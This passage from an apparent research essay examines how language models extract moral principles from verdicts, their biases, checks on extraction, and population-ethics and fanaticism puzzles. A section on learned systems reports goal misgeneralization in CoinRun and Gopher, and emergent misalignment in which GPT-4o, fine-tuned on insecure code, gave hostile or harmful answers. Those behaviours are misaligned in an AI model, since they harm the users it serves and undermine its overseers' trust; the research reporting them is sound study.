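| AlpacaEval reversed, 65 test pairs | GPT-3.5-Turbo | 36% | 39% |
| AlpacaEval reversed, 324 test pairs | GPT-4o | 34% | 61% |
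| AlpacaEval reversed, 324 test pairs | GPT-3.5-Turbo | 46% | 54% |

GPT-4o could therefore extract and follow principles that it would normally oppose. GPT-3.5-Turbo used the same constitutions for AlpacaEval, which GPT-4o had written, but performed near or below chance. Since GPT-4o had already found the principles, GPT-3.5-Turbo's difficulty was in applying them.

These successes are less impressive than they look, because a model can match many reversed labels just by reversing its default choices. Doing this with GPT-4o would have matched 72% of the labels on the smaller AlpacaEval test, more than the constitutions did. Findeis and colleagues suggest that a few principles opposed to a model's preferences may lead it to adopt an "opposite persona" and also reverse choices that the principles don't cover.

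The published constitutions for the artificial data fit this suggestion. All three examples from the ordinary labels favour accurate or factual answers. With the labels reversed, only one of three favours inaccuracy, and the others favour answers that are vague, unhelpful or unenthusiastic. Both of these others still matched at least 22 of the 30 reversed labels. Only 20 of the pairs were about helpfulness or politeness, so the judge must have chosen a falsehood at least twice without any principle about truth. Three constitutions are a small sample, but GPT-3.5-Turbo seems to have been more likely to write a principle in favour of truth than one against it, and the accuracy score did not reveal that the principle against truth was missing.

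Testing candidate principles against the labels made the largest difference. When the researchers selected candidates at random instead, the resulting constitutions matched 69% of the ordinary artificial labels and 31% of the reversed ones. The judge therefore chose the truthful, helpful or polite answer about 69% of the time whether or not the labels were reversed. Either the untested principles depended little on the labels or the judge did not follow them. Results varied widely between runs, so the near-perfect match between the two rates may be luck. On the smaller AlpacaEval test with reversed labels, skipping the testing step lowered accuracy from 66% to 41%.

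Findeis and colleagues suggest that repeating principles may also help overcome a strong bias in the model. Leaving duplicates in the constitution raised accuracy on the reversed AlpacaEval labels from 66% to 70%, but this gain is well within the variation between runs, and repetition made no difference on the reversed artificial data.

GPT-3.5-Turbo and GPT-4o are old models, and newer research on whether models can learn reversed labels from examples is mixed. *Semantic Anchors in In-Context Learning* (2025) reports that small models shown inverted sentiment labels followed them only about 52% of the time, roughly the rate expected by chance. The paper also stresses a "semantic override rate" of zero, but that rate is always zero because it counts only answers that match both the true label and its opposite. In *Understanding In-Context Learning Beyond Transformers* (2025), however, all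 the models learned reversed labels, including some with just over a billion parameters.

The number of examples may explain part of the difference. *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering* (2025) reports that a model needed substantially more examples to adopt flipped sentiment labels than to adopt a persona, as expected if it had a strong prior against the flipped labels. A related problem affects executors. *Absurd World* (2026) tests models on small, fully specified tasks and describes failures that arise specifically when explicit rules contradict what a model has learned to expect.

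### What models and people emphasise

We can compare the considerations that models and people raise about the same dilemmas to see which way an extractor's defaults might lean. *MoReBench* (2025) contains 1,000 moral dilemmas, for which 53 experts in moral philosophy listed points that a good analysis should include or avoid. In *Are LLMs Bad at Moral Reasoning?*, eleven models wrote their own lists for the 500 of these dilemmas that are public.

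The researchers then took the 100 dilemmas where the philosophers' lists seemed to contain the most points that the models had missed, and counted the points that appeared in only one of the two lists. Even in these dilemmas, 5,748 points appeared only in a model's list and 2,542 only in the philosophers', summed over the eleven models. The table gives the main types of points and each type's share of its column's total.

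| Type of consideration | Only in the philosophers' lists | Only in the models' lists |
|---|---|---|
| Consequences, harm or benefit | 917 (36%) | 878 (15%) |
| Practical wisdom or framing | 542 (21%) | 2,559 (45%) |
| Uncertainty and the limits of one's perspective | 285 (11%) | 829 (14%) |
| Duties, rights or autonomy | 237 (9%) | 397 (7%) |
| Obligations of a role | 176 (7%) | 173 (3%) |

The shares are more informative than the counts because the models added more points overall. Many of these points were about how to reason, such as presenting a dilemma in a balanced way. The models also added many more points than the philosophers about deception or manipulation (185 to 23) and respect for dignity (50 to 4). The philosophers added more about effects on careers, money or reputation (152 to 85). An extractor with the same habits as the models might conclude that a judge condemned an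 act for being deceptive when the judge was worried about somebody losing a job.

Despite these differences, the lists had much in common. On a sample of 100 dilemmas, lists from Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro covered 84% to 89% of what the philosophers had included. A language model, which may have its own biases, also assigned the types in the table. A list of what a good analysis should mention does not show which considerations would decide a verdict.

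Models also seem to rely on a narrower range of values than the general public. In *The Pluralistic Moral Gap*, Russo, Röttger and colleagues (2025) compared the reasons that people and language models gave for their verdicts on 1,618 real dilemmas from an online forum. They sorted the reasons into 60 values. Each group's ten most common values accounted for 82% of the models' mentions and 35% of people's. The two groups shared nine of these ten values, but autonomy made up 22% of the models' mentions and 5.5% of people's. The gap may be partly because many commenters vary more than repeated answers from a few models. Still, an extractor with this tendency could correctly report a person's most common values and miss the rarer ones.

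MoReBench also reports that models favor act utilitarianism and Kantian ethics. An extractor with the same bias would be more likely to propose saving the greater number, or the means rule, than the contact rule.

The stability of these emphases varies by model and topic. For *Mapping the Moral Foundations of Machines* (2026), Oliver, Crawley and colleagues had six chatbots rate 90 short descriptions of wrongdoing, five times each. The correlation between a chatbot's repeated ratings ranged from 0.51 for Gemini 2.0 Flash to 0.77 for GPT-4, where 1 is perfect consistency. On average, the chatbots rated unfairness as most wrong and disloyalty as least wrong, and they were least consistent about loyalty and authority. These are older chatbots, and the descriptions of disloyalty may have involved milder wrongs.

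Chawla, Thompson and Young (2026), in *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences*, repeatedly asked seven open-weight models which of two people a runaway car should kill. For six of the models, they found a mixture of rankings rather than a single one. If a model like that were used to extract principles, its prior could differ from run to run. The exception, Gemma 4 31B, consistently protected children and pregnant women. Its ranking had almost no correlation (0.06) with that of Gemma 3 12B, an earlier model from the same family.

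### Four checks on an extraction

One test is to reverse every verdict and check whether the extractor's principles change. If they stay the same, the extractor is ignoring the verdicts. On the reversed trolley list, pushing the man is permissible and diverting the trolley to save five is wrong, so an extractor that still returns a ban on using people as means has failed. But passing shows little about how the extractor chooses between rival principles. The reversed means rule and the reversed contact rule fit the reversed list equally well, so an extractor could pass and still favour one over the other by nine to one. Findeis and colleagues tested this check in published experiments, though on chatbot preferences rather than moral verdicts.

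The researcher can also shuffle the verdicts, keeping the cases and the number of "wrong" verdicts but assigning the verdicts to cases at random. Suppose a principle about autonomy appears in 18 of 20 runs on the real verdicts and 17 of 20 on shuffled ones, while a principle about promises appears in 18 of 20 runs on the real verdicts and only 1 of 20 on shuffled ones. The principle about promises depends on the verdicts, but the one about autonomy probably comes from the extractor's habits or the subject matter of the cases. The person may still value autonomy, but these runs are almost no evidence of it.

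The comparison should use the candidate principles from before ICAI's testing step, since that step would discard most principles that match shuffled verdicts only by chance. It also needs a long list of cases, because there are only ten ways to assign two "permissible" and three "wrong" verdicts to the five trolley cases, and one of them is the original.

Findeis and colleagues did not shuffle labels, so this check remains a proposal. They ran a similar test by adapting a method called PopAlign so that a model wrote principles for each pair without seeing any labels. With GPT-4o, the adapted method's choices matched 30% of the reversed AlpacaEval labels, close to the default judge's 27%. Many of its principles resembled those in the extracted constitutions, so finding a plausible principle in a constitution does not show that it came from the data.

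One test is to repeat the extraction with a different model while keeping the executor the same, as in any comparison of runs. A principle that only one model proposes may reflect that model's defaults. In published work, DeepSeek and GPT-4o-mini produced contrasting constitutions, which is evidence that the content can change with the model.

Knowing who developed two models is not enough to tell how similar their defaults are. When Clifford and colleagues had models apply the same unrefined principles, GPT-4o agreed with DeepSeek v3.1 about 80% of the time on which answer a principle favoured, and with GPT-4o-mini about 74%, although the uncertainty is large enough that the order could be reversed. It therefore makes sense to choose extractors whose judgments are known to differ. Even then, switching models will not reveal a bias that every available model shares, such as giving loyalty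 too little weight.

A researcher could disguise the subject matter by replacing "uses a death as a means" with "has a blue tag", "kills by bodily contact" with "has a round tag", and the verdicts with "accepted" and "rejected". The numbers of people saved and killed could become two unlabelled quantities. Nothing in the disguised list favours one tag over the other, so a neutral extractor should base its rule on each about half the time. If the extractor chooses the means rule nine times in ten on the original list and the blue tag five times in ten on the disguised one, the moral wording probably accounts for the difference. Swapping the tags in half the runs would cancel out any preference for "blue" or "round".

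This check bears most directly on the choice between the means and contact rules, but someone must first decide which features to record, and the disguise removes all the others. Its use in extracting principles is also still only a proposal. In a partial precedent, Russo and colleagues rewrote forum posts to hide their source while keeping the moral subject. They kept only the 7.2% of posts that GPT-4o-mini did not identify as coming from the forum in any of three attempts. Hiding the fact that a dilemma is moral could be harder still.

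### Whether a humanlike prior helps

A defender of language models as extractors can reply that some prior is unavoidable. Without one, the patterns that fit a list of verdicts split evenly on every unjudged kind of case. A model trained on human writing may also have a better prior than a researcher could design, because the judges are human too. If, among people who give the five trolley verdicts and hold one of these two rules, nine in ten hold the means rule, then an extractor that favours it by nine to one has the right prior and will describe most of those people correctly from fewer verdicts.

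The large overlap between the models' and philosophers' lists gives this reply some support. But a prior that suits most people makes extraction less accurate for everyone else. When Chawla and colleagues applied their analysis to human choices about the runaway car, the largest component (59% weight) favored saving children and pregnant women, while another (26%) favored saving doctors and executives instead. Gemma 4 31B's choices resembled only the first, so as an extractor it might misdescribe someone with the minority view, especially if it had only a few of that person's verdicts.

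Whether the prior is acceptable also depends on the purpose. A psychologist who wants to predict typical judgments may benefit from a model whose prior reflects what most people think. Someone extracting the principles of a particular community has more reason to worry, because the model may fill gaps with the majority's values. An ethicist might welcome a principle that came from the model if good arguments support it, but should then attribute it to the model rather than present it as the principle behind the verdicts.

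## Comparing rivals on extreme and unprecedented cases

Rival principles that agree about nearly every ordinary case can disagree completely about an extreme one. Suppose somebody has judged many small rescues and always prefers to save more people. Two extractions turn these verdicts into rules about value. On the linear rule, saving n lives has a value of n. On the curved rule, it has a value of

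100(1 − exp(−n/100)),

which is close to n when n is small but never exceeds 100. When the result is uncertain, both rules multiply each possible value by its probability.

| Option | Linear rule | Curved rule |
|---|---|---|
| Save 5 people for certain | 5 | 4.9 |
| Even chance of saving 20 | 10 | 9.1 |
| Save 500 for certain | 500 | 99.3 |
| One-in-a-thousand chance of saving a million | 1,000 | 0.1 |

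For small rescues, the rules differ only when the options are nearly equal. But in a choice between the last two options, the linear rule favours the gamble by 1,000 to 500, while the curved rule favours the certainty by 99.3 to 0.1. The curved rule would also favour saving one person for certain over the gamble.

Verdicts on large rescues would not necessarily help us choose between the rules. On both rules, saving more people is better whenever the results are certain, so the rules agree on every such choice, however large the numbers. Verdicts on the small rescues also don't determine the curved rule's ceiling. If we replace both 100s in the formula with a million, saving five people has a value of 5.0, saving 500 has a value of 499.9, and the gamble has a value of 632, so this version of the curved rule favours the gamble.

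### Why the tails come apart

Two measures can agree closely overall even when the highest case on one is not the highest on the other. *Why the tails come apart* (Lewis, 2015) gives an example from tennis, where good players tend to serve fast, but the players with the fastest recorded serves were not the very best of their time. On a graph of two correlated measures, the points roughly fill a tilted ellipse, whose rightmost point is not its highest. A stronger correlation makes the ellipse narrower, but it becomes a line only when the correlation is perfect.

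The reason is that other factors also affect the outcome. Lewis imagines that wealth depends equally on intelligence and conscientiousness, which are independent. Suppose ten people are four standard deviations above average in intelligence, and 500 are three above. The most conscientious of the ten will typically be about 1.5 standard deviations above average on that trait, for a combined score of 5.5. The most conscientious of the 500 will be about 3 above, for a combined score of 6. The richest person will therefore probably come from the larger, slightly less intelligent group.

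The gap between the measures grows with distance from the average. If two normally distributed measures have correlation r, something x standard deviations above average on one will be, on average, only rx standard deviations above average on the other. If r is 0.5, the gap is half a standard deviation when x is 1 and two standard deviations when x is 4. An agent that picks the top-scoring option from a million will usually choose a more extreme option than one that picks from ten, so it has more to lose from using the wrong measure.

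The blogger Scott Alexander applies the idea to concepts such as happiness. Scandinavian countries come first when researchers ask people to rate their lives, Latin American countries when they ask about positive emotions, and African countries when they ask about meaning. A child learns the word "happy" from clear examples on which all three measures agree, such as a millionaire with a loving family and a prisoner in chronic pain. Two children may therefore learn slightly different concepts and not notice until someone asks whether Finland is happier than Costa Rica.

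Alexander thinks that people learn morality in the same way. Utilitarians, religious believers and defenders of strict rules agree that stealing from the poor is wrong and giving to charity is good, but they would want someone with the power to remake the world to do very different things. Alexander doubts that the ellipse is the right picture for morality, because a person with the strongest grip still has strong arms, whereas one moral theory's ideal world may be abominable according to another. He compares moral theories to train lines that share a stretch of track and then run to opposite sides of the map. A person who cares about the aims of several theories may find every theory's ideal world repugnant.

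### Three kinds of new case

Extreme size is only one way in which a case can be new.

- **More of a familiar quantity.** Somebody who has judged rescues of five people must judge a rescue of a million.
- **A new combination of familiar features.** Somebody who has judged lies and broken promises separately must judge an act that involves both.
- **A feature absent from every judged case.** Somebody who has only judged cases about ordinary people must decide whether ten running copies of one mind count as ten.

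If every pattern of verdicts is admissible, past verdicts settle nothing about any of these. Under milder assumptions, they give some guidance about quantities and combinations. If saving more lives is always better, we can extend the verdicts on small rescues to rank any two certain rescues, however large, but not to decide how large a risk is worth taking. If wrongs add up, and the verdicts imply that a lie has a badness of 1 and a broken promise a badness of 2, we can estimate that an act involving both has a badness of 3. The particularists' holism is a reason to doubt that wrongs always add up, and so to doubt this estimate.

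For an absent feature, there is no estimate. Suppose a principle scores an act as

score = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + vz,

where x₁ and x₂ are features that varied among the judged cases and z is one that was always zero. The last term is then zero in every judged case, whatever v is. A weight of 1, 0 or minus a million fits equally well, and another million verdicts on cases without the feature would not narrow the range.

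Suppose an agent can save either five people or a computer that is running ten identical copies of one person's mind. Let z be the number of duplicates beyond the first, and v the weight given to each. Here z is 9, so the computer counts as 1 + 9v minds, which is ten if v is 1 and one if v is 0. The means rule reproduces all five trolley verdicts with either value, because none of those cases involved a duplicate.

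Ignoring the unfamiliar feature does not settle how to count ten running copies of one mind. Someone who counts minds and ignores duplication gets ten, while someone who counts different minds and ignores how often each is running gets one. A person's reasons for their judgments can help when the judgments alone don't decide between these counts. If they condemn killing because it ends experiences, that gives some support to counting each copy, provided that copies have their own experiences.

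These categories depend partly on how we describe the cases. The trapdoor case looks like a new combination of familiar features, but the five verdicts never separate those features, so they provide almost as little evidence about the weight of either feature alone as if that feature had been absent.

### The repugnant conclusion

Population size seldom varies in everyday moral judgments, because most acts we judge affect how well people live, not how many people ever exist. In *Overpopulation and the Quality of Life* (1986), Derek Parfit calls comparisons between populations of different sizes "unfamiliar" and considers two principles for making them. The better outcome is the one with more total well-being on the total principle, and the one with more well-being per person on the average principle.

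When the number of people is fixed, the two principles always agree, since the total is just the average multiplied by that number. They are not the only ones. For a population of N people, take any number a and let

value = Nᵃ × average well-being.

If a is 1, this is the total principle, and if a is 0, it is the average principle. Changing a doesn't change the ranking of outcomes with the same N, so we can't learn anything about a from verdicts on those outcomes.

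*In Defence of Repugnance* (Huemer 2008) gives an example in which a level of well-being above zero makes a life worth living.

| World | Population and well-being | Total | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 million people at 100 | 100 million | 100 |
| A+ | The same people at 101, and 99 million more at 1 | 200 million | 2 |
| Z | The same 100 million people as in A+, all at 3 | 300 million | 3 |

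World Z is better than A if a is above about 0.76, and worse if a is below that. The total principle therefore implies what Parfit named the *repugnant conclusion*, that for any large population with an excellent quality of life, some much larger population would be better, even though its members' lives were barely worth living. Parfit pictures these lives as painless but drab, with nothing but "muzak and potatoes". Most people find it hard to believe that such a world would be better.

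Rejecting the total principle does not avoid the problem. Huemer derives the same conclusion in three steps, adapting an argument of Parfit's.

1. A+ is better than A, because everyone in A gains and the extra people have lives worth living.
2. Z is better than A+, because the same people exist, their total and average well-being are higher, and well-being is more equal.
3. If Z is better than A+ and A+ is better than A, then Z is better than A.

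Anyone who thinks that A is better than Z must reject at least one step. The average principle rejects the first, but it has a highly counterintuitive implication. Starting from A, adding one person at −10 barely changes the average, while adding a million people at 20 lowers it to 60. The average principle therefore implies that adding the one miserable person is better than adding the million happy ones.

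A *critical-level* principle also rejects the first step, because it subtracts some positive level from each person's well-being before adding up the total. If that level is 10, a life at 3 counts as −7 and a life of torment at −100 counts as −110. A world of 16 million people at level 3 then totals −112 million, which is worse than the total of −110 million for a world of one million people in torment.

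Parfit's tentative answer, *perfectionism*, rejects the second step. Suppose moving towards Z means losing first Mozart's music, then Haydn's, then Venice. A perfectionist says that losing one of the best things in life can make the world worse even if the people affected gain a great deal overall. Parfit admitted that the view sometimes seemed crazy to him, and that music ranges in quality fairly smoothly from Mozart to muzak. Huemer objects that if Mozart is only slightly better than Haydn, it is hard to see how losing Mozart could outweigh benefits to others, however large.

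Other philosophers reject the third step and allow "better than" to run in a circle. Huemer replies that a person with circular preferences would pay to exchange A for A+, then A+ for Z, then Z for A, and end up with A again but less money.

### Tiny chances of vast value

The linear and curved rules lead to a similar dispute about risk. In *In Defense of Fanaticism*, Wilkinson (2022) imagines a donor with $2,000. One charity would certainly use it to prevent a death from malaria. The other studies how to run blissful human minds on an exotic form of matter in the distant future, and the donation has a tiny chance of creating infinitely many such lives. Even if the chance is 1 in 10^100, a donor who maximises expected value and sets no upper limit on value should fund the research. *Fanaticism* is the view that such verdicts are right, even when the possible gain is finite. Wilkinson also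 assumes that artificial lives would matter as much as biological ones, so the case combines vast numbers and tiny probabilities with an unfamiliar kind of mind.

Beckstead and Thomas (2023), in *A paradox for tiny probabilities and enormous values*, show why fanaticism is hard to avoid. In their example, a dying person has a ticket for one more year of happy life. The devil offers to exchange it for one that gives ten years with probability 0.999. Each further exchange multiplies the years by ten and the probability by 0.999. Here is how the two rules value the first few deals, with years in place of lives.

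| Years | Probability | Linear rule | Curved rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1.0 |
| 10 | 0.999 | 10 | 9.5 |
| 100 | 0.998 | 99.8 | 63.1 |
| 1,000 | 0.997 | 997 | 99.7 |
| 10,000 | 0.996 | 9,960 | 99.6 |

Each exchange looks attractive, but after 50,000 of them the ticket has less than a 1 in 10^21 chance of working, so the person will almost certainly die that night. Someone who follows the linear rule makes every exchange, while someone who follows the curved rule stops at 1,000 years and would refuse any number of extra years in exchange for another 0.1% of the probability.

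Beckstead and Thomas prove that every theory has at least one of three defects. On a *reckless* theory, it is better to give up any certain benefit, however large, for an arbitrarily small chance of a large enough one. On a *timid* theory, past some point, no increase in the benefit can make up for a slight fall in its probability. On the remaining theories, B can be better than A and C better than B without C being better than A. Maximising expected value is reckless if value is unbounded and timid if it is bounded.

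Timid theories have surprising drawbacks. Suppose a raffle gives a 10% chance of saving 1,000 people. It seems clearly better if a win usually saves 10,000 people but one win in a hundred saves only 999. Suppose we make 1,000 changes like this, including the first, each multiplying the usual number saved by ten and reducing the number saved in the rare bad result by one. The raffle then gives a 9.9% chance of saving 10^1003 people, and otherwise saves nobody. A theory that ranks this no higher than the original raffle implies either that at least one change was not an improvement, or that a series of improvements can fail to lead to something better.

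A ceiling on value can also make distant events relevant. If the curved rule counts everyone saved anywhere, saving five people adds 4.9 when nobody else has been saved but only 0.03 when 500 have been saved in another galaxy. If breaking a promise subtracts 1 unit, whether the agent should break it to save five people depends on events the agent cannot affect. Russell's *On Two Arguments for Fanaticism* (2021) examines arguments of this type, and Wilkinson's *Egyptology and Fanaticism* defends one of them against Russell's objections.

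Reckless theories also have problems. Beckstead and Thomas argue that these theories conflict with very plausible principles about when one gamble is better than another, and that they rank any chance of an infinite benefit, however small, above any guaranteed finite benefit.

Ignoring very small probabilities, which seems a natural compromise, gives results that depend on how finely we describe the outcomes. An even chance of ten happy years is far too probable to ignore. But those years could go in countless slightly different ways, each with a tiny probability, and a rule that ignored them all would give that chance no value.

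### Whether verdicts on extreme cases are evidence

Verdicts on extreme cases can't do much to separate rival principles if people can't judge those cases reliably. Huemer argues that we can't grasp very large numbers. We would be hardly more excited by a promise of a billion years of pleasure than by a promise of a million. We also underestimate how small quantities add up. Most people guess that a sheet of paper a thousandth of an inch thick would be less than a hundred feet thick after 50 folds, but it would be about 18 million miles thick. Both mistakes would make Z, whose value comes from the size of its population, seem worse than it is. We may also be influenced by whether we would rather live in A or Z.

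Wilkinson makes a similar case about small probabilities. In one study, jurors were as likely to convict on fingerprint evidence with a 1 in 100 chance of a false match as on evidence with a 1 in a million chance. People who treat a 1% risk as zero are poor judges of a chance of 1 in 10^100.

Parfit accepted part of this worry. Robert Nozick had objected to utilitarianism by imagining a monster that gains more happiness from any resources than everyone else loses by giving them up. Parfit answered that the monster's life would have to be millions of times more worth living than ours, which nobody can imagine, so the example can't test a principle. But he argued that we can imagine drab lives, and then need only suppose that there are very many of them. Parfit (2016) adds that even if we can't picture the numbers, we can understand the belief that no number of such lives would be better.

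The reply shows that the verdict about Z is intelligible, but it doesn't answer Huemer's charge of bias. Shared biases are especially harmful to an extraction because asking more people doesn't cancel them out, and they may even make an unreliable verdict look certain. A psychologist can still use the verdict to predict what people will say about Z, but someone who wants to know whether Z is better should give it less weight than a verdict on an ordinary case.

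Even a reliable verdict might be irrelevant if the case could never arise. In *What Should We Agree on about the Repugnant Conclusion?* (Zuber, Venkatesh and colleagues, 2021), 29 researchers agree that a theory is not inadequate merely because it implies the repugnant conclusion, but they disagree about why. Some argue that population theories may agree on every feasible choice, and that practical cases should count for more than impossible ones when we choose between theories.

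Parfit had rejected that defence in 1986. He imagined holding that only the relief and prevention of suffering matter, which implies that it would be best to destroy all life painlessly. If he thought this outcome terrible, he could not defend the theory by saying that nobody can bring it about. His argument is convincing if the principle is meant as a general account of what makes outcomes good. A principle offered only as a summary of verdicts on ordinary life is a weaker claim, and its author can state the range of cases it covers. But a system that applies the principle outside that range will still get an answer, which the verdicts do not support.

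Another response is to write the extreme cases into the principle as exceptions. The essay *Against being fanatical* compares choosing a moral theory to fitting a curve and suggests a rule like "maximise expected value, except when somebody offers an absurd reward at absurd odds". It argues that simplicity has only finite value, so an important enough verdict can justify a bend in the curve. Such a rule fits the verdict, but the devil's offers remain a problem for it. The exception has to begin at one of the 50,000 exchanges, where the rule turns down ten times as many years to avoid a 0.1% fall in probability.

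### Learned systems in changed circumstances

Researchers have observed trained systems following the wrong rule when circumstances changed, a failure they call *goal misgeneralization*. Langosco and colleagues demonstrated it in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2022) with CoinRun, a video game in which an agent earns a reward for reaching a coin. During training, the coin was always at the right-hand end of the level. When the researchers moved it elsewhere, the agent still avoided obstacles skilfully but often ran past the coin to the end. "Get the coin" and "go to the end" had fitted the training levels equally well, just as the means and contact rules both fit the five verdicts.

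The failure also occurs in language models. In *Goal Misgeneralization: Why Correct Specifications Aren't Enough For Correct Goals* (2022), Shah and colleagues gave the language model Gopher example dialogues in which it had to ask for the values of two unknown quantities before doing a sum. When a new sum had no unknowns, the model still asked a needless question before answering. The examples fitted both "ask for what you need" and "always ask something first".

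In *Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Betley and colleagues trained GPT-4o on thousands of coding requests answered with insecure code that the user had not asked for. The model then gave harmful or hostile answers about 20% of the time to selected questions unrelated to code. This effect largely disappeared when the training requests said that the insecure code was for a computer security class. The code was the same, so the difference lay in what the examples implied about the assistant's motives.

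These experiments don't show how often such failures occur, since the researchers designed them to produce or reveal one. Identically trained networks that differ only in their random seed can also diverge on altered inputs. More varied training helps, as Langosco and colleagues found when they placed the coin at random in a small share of the training levels and the agent missed it less often. But this remedy requires someone to notice beforehand that the coin is always at the end of the level, and in a large body of training data nobody can check every pair of features that might later stop occurring together.

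## Choosing new cases that tell rivals apart

Anyone with two or more rival principles can follow a routine to look for a *discriminating case*, a new case on which the rivals give different verdicts, and then ask the person to judge it.

1. List the rivals and estimate how probable each one is.
2. Generate candidate cases, for example by recombining the features of old cases or by having a language model write new ones.
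3. Apply every rival to every candidate, using the same executor throughout.
4. Score each candidate by how far the rivals disagree about it.
5. Ask the person to judge the case with the highest score.
6. Revise the probabilities in light of the answer, then go back to step 2. Stop when no case scores high enough to be worth asking about.

Rivals that agree on every possible case always score zero, so this routine can't separate them.

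### Scoring a case

In 1956 the statistician Dennis Lindley proposed measuring an experiment by the information it provides. His measure comes from Claude Shannon's theory of communication, in which the uncertainty over possibilities with probabilities p₁, p₂ and so on is

H = −Σᵢ pᵢ log₂ pᵢ.

The *expected information gain* of a case is the current uncertainty about the rival principles minus the average uncertainty that will remain after the person answers, with each possible answer weighted by its probability. Uncertainty is measured in bits, and a fair coin toss has one bit of uncertainty.

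Suppose the means, contact and weighing rules are equally probable, so the uncertainty is log₂ 3, or 1.58 bits. The probability that the person will call pulling the trapdoor lever permissible is one in three, and that answer would leave only the contact rule and no uncertainty. The probability of "wrong" is two in three, and that answer would leave the means and weighing rules equally probable, with one bit of uncertainty. The average remaining uncertainty is 0.67 bits, so the case is expected to reduce uncertainty by 0.92 bits.

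| Case | Means rule | Contact rule | Weighing rule | Gain in bits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drop a man through a trapdoor to save five | wrong | permissible | wrong | 0.92 |
| Shove a bystander to his death to reach a switch that saves five | permissible | wrong | permissible | 0.92 |
| Push a man to save a thousand | wrong | wrong | permissible | 0.92 |
| Manufacture Foot's drug | permissible | permissible | permissible | 0 |

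A yes-or-no answer can't provide more than one bit, so no single case can decide among three equally probable rivals. The trapdoor and the thousand together provide the full 1.58 bits needed, because each rule predicts a different pair of answers. The trapdoor and the shove together provide only 0.92 bits, because both only separate the contact rule from the other two. Someone who scored all the cases once and asked about the top two could waste the second question, so the routine recalculates the scores after each answer.

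Lindley intended the measure for experiments whose purpose is to gain knowledge rather than reach a decision. A developer deciding how an AI system will act may prefer a lower-scoring case that will come up every day.

### How often people change their verdicts

The calculation assumed that people always answer as their principle implies. If they sometimes slip, it is easier to use an equivalent formula:

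gain = H(answer) − average over rivals of H(answer, given that rival).

The last term is the uncertainty about the answer that would remain if we knew the person's rule. If one answer in ten is a slip, the probability of "permissible" in the trapdoor case is 1/3 × 0.9 + 2/3 × 0.1, or 0.37. The uncertainty about the answer is then 0.95 bits, of which slips account for 0.47, leaving a gain of 0.48.

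| Share of answers that are slips | Gain from the trapdoor case in bits |
|---|---|
| 0% | 0.92 |
| 1% | 0.84 |
| 10% | 0.48 |
| 20% | 0.25 |
| 30% | 0.11 |

The slip rate therefore matters, and several studies have estimated it by asking people the same question more than once. Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong (2022), in *How Stable are Moral Judgments?*, had 288 people rate six dilemmas about sacrificing one person to save five twice, about a week apart. On average, 14% of the ratings crossed the scale's midpoint. The figure was 10% for the footbridge case, 8% for the organ case and 20% for the least stable dilemma. If everybody slips independently at the same rate p, two answers differ with probability 2p(1 − p), so reversal rates of 10% and 20% correspond to slip rates of about 5% and 11%.

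Most of these reversals did not come from reflection. In a third round, people who had changed a rating were more likely than others to change it again. People who said that thinking or talking about the dilemmas had changed their minds accounted for about a fifth of the reversals.

Slips are more common when the choice is close. Boerstler, Keswani and colleagues (2024), in *On The Stability of Moral Preferences*, asked people which of two patients should receive a kidney, and repeated some pairs in up to ten sessions over two weeks. In the larger of their two studies, people gave their own usual answer about 99% of the time on uncontroversial pairs and 86% to 88% of the time on controversial ones. Among controversial pairs, answers were least stable when the person seemed to give the two patients similar priority. People took longer over their unusual answers than over their usual ones,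 so haste was not the obvious cause. This is a problem for the routine, because a case that divides plausible principles may also be one that the person finds close.

Keswani, Cousins and colleagues (2025), in *Moral Change or Noise?*, repeated the kidney questions with 404 people, who changed their answers 6% to 20% of the time. The researchers also fitted a separate statistical model to each person's answers in each session. The longer the time between two sessions, the less the two models' predictions agreed. Some people seemed to be simplifying how they decided, while others seemed to vary at random. Researchers treat every change as noise if they average the old and new answers, or as an improvement if they keep only the latest.

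Repeating a question reduces the effect of random slips, but asking about a different case is often more informative. At a slip rate of 10%, asking about the trapdoor twice has an expected gain of 0.68 bits, while asking once about the trapdoor and once about the thousand has an expected gain of 0.89 bits. The calculation assumes that the person does not remember the first answer. Researchers can make remembering less likely by changing the order in which the patients and their features appear, as Boerstler and colleagues did.

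### Letting a committee choose

It is often hard to say how probable each rival is, especially when the rivals are constitutions written in English. *Query by committee* replaces the calculation with a vote. *Committee-Based Sample Selection for Probabilistic Classifiers* (2011) describes a simple version in which a program draws a case at random, picks two hypotheses at random from those that fit all the answers so far, and asks about the case only if the two disagree.

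Choosing cases this way can greatly reduce the number needed. *QBDC* (2015) summarises a proof for a simple kind of classifier, later extended to a broader class of problems. The error falls roughly in proportion to one over the number of examples when they are chosen at random, but exponentially when a committee chooses them. To see why, suppose that in a version of the weighing rule, the weight on a death used as a means could be any of 1,024 consecutive whole numbers. Each question asks whether it would be permissible to push one man to save some number of people. If that number is always in the middle of the remaining range, ten questions identify the weight. If the numbers are random, about 170 possible weights remain on average after ten questions.

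A single mistaken answer can ruin this search by eliminating the half of the range that contains the right weight. With enough mistakes, no hypothesis fits all the answers, so no committee can be formed. *An Active Learning Framework for Constructing High-fidelity Mobility Maps* (2020) recommends training each committee member on a different random resample of the data. For moral principles, this would mean extracting each constitution from a different resample of the verdicts and no longer requiring a perfect fit.

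In the earlier example of ten extraction runs, six of which returned the means rule, the trapdoor splits the committee seven to three and the thousand splits it nine to one. These splits partly reflect how often the extractor returns each principle. Giving each distinct principle one vote makes the two cases equally useful again. Executor noise can also make a case look more useful than it is. If ten vague constitutions each produce "wrong" half the time at random, the committee splits evenly on every case, but the answers don't distinguish the constitutions. Running each constitution several times on the same case reveals the noise, and the formula for slips then gives that case a gain of zero.

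### Cases built for disagreement

Random cases may fail to separate rivals even when the rivals are very different. In *Testing the limits of natural language models for predicting human language judgments*, Golan, Siegelman and colleagues (2022) compared nine language models, from simple tables of word pairs to GPT-2. They asked 100 native English speakers which of two eight-word sentences they would be more likely to encounter, and checked which models ranked the sentences as the speakers did.

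When the researchers randomly paired sentences from Reddit comments, the models mostly preferred the same sentence and did not differ significantly in how well they predicted people's choices. The researchers then searched for *controversial* pairs, in which one model rated only the first sentence as probable and another model only the second. In one such pair, GPT-2 favoured a question about where Vernon Roche was, while ELECTRA and all ten people who saw the pair favoured a sentence about what causes rust. Over many such pairs, the models differed clearly, with GPT-2 and RoBERTa predicting people's choices best and the table of word pairs predicting them worst.

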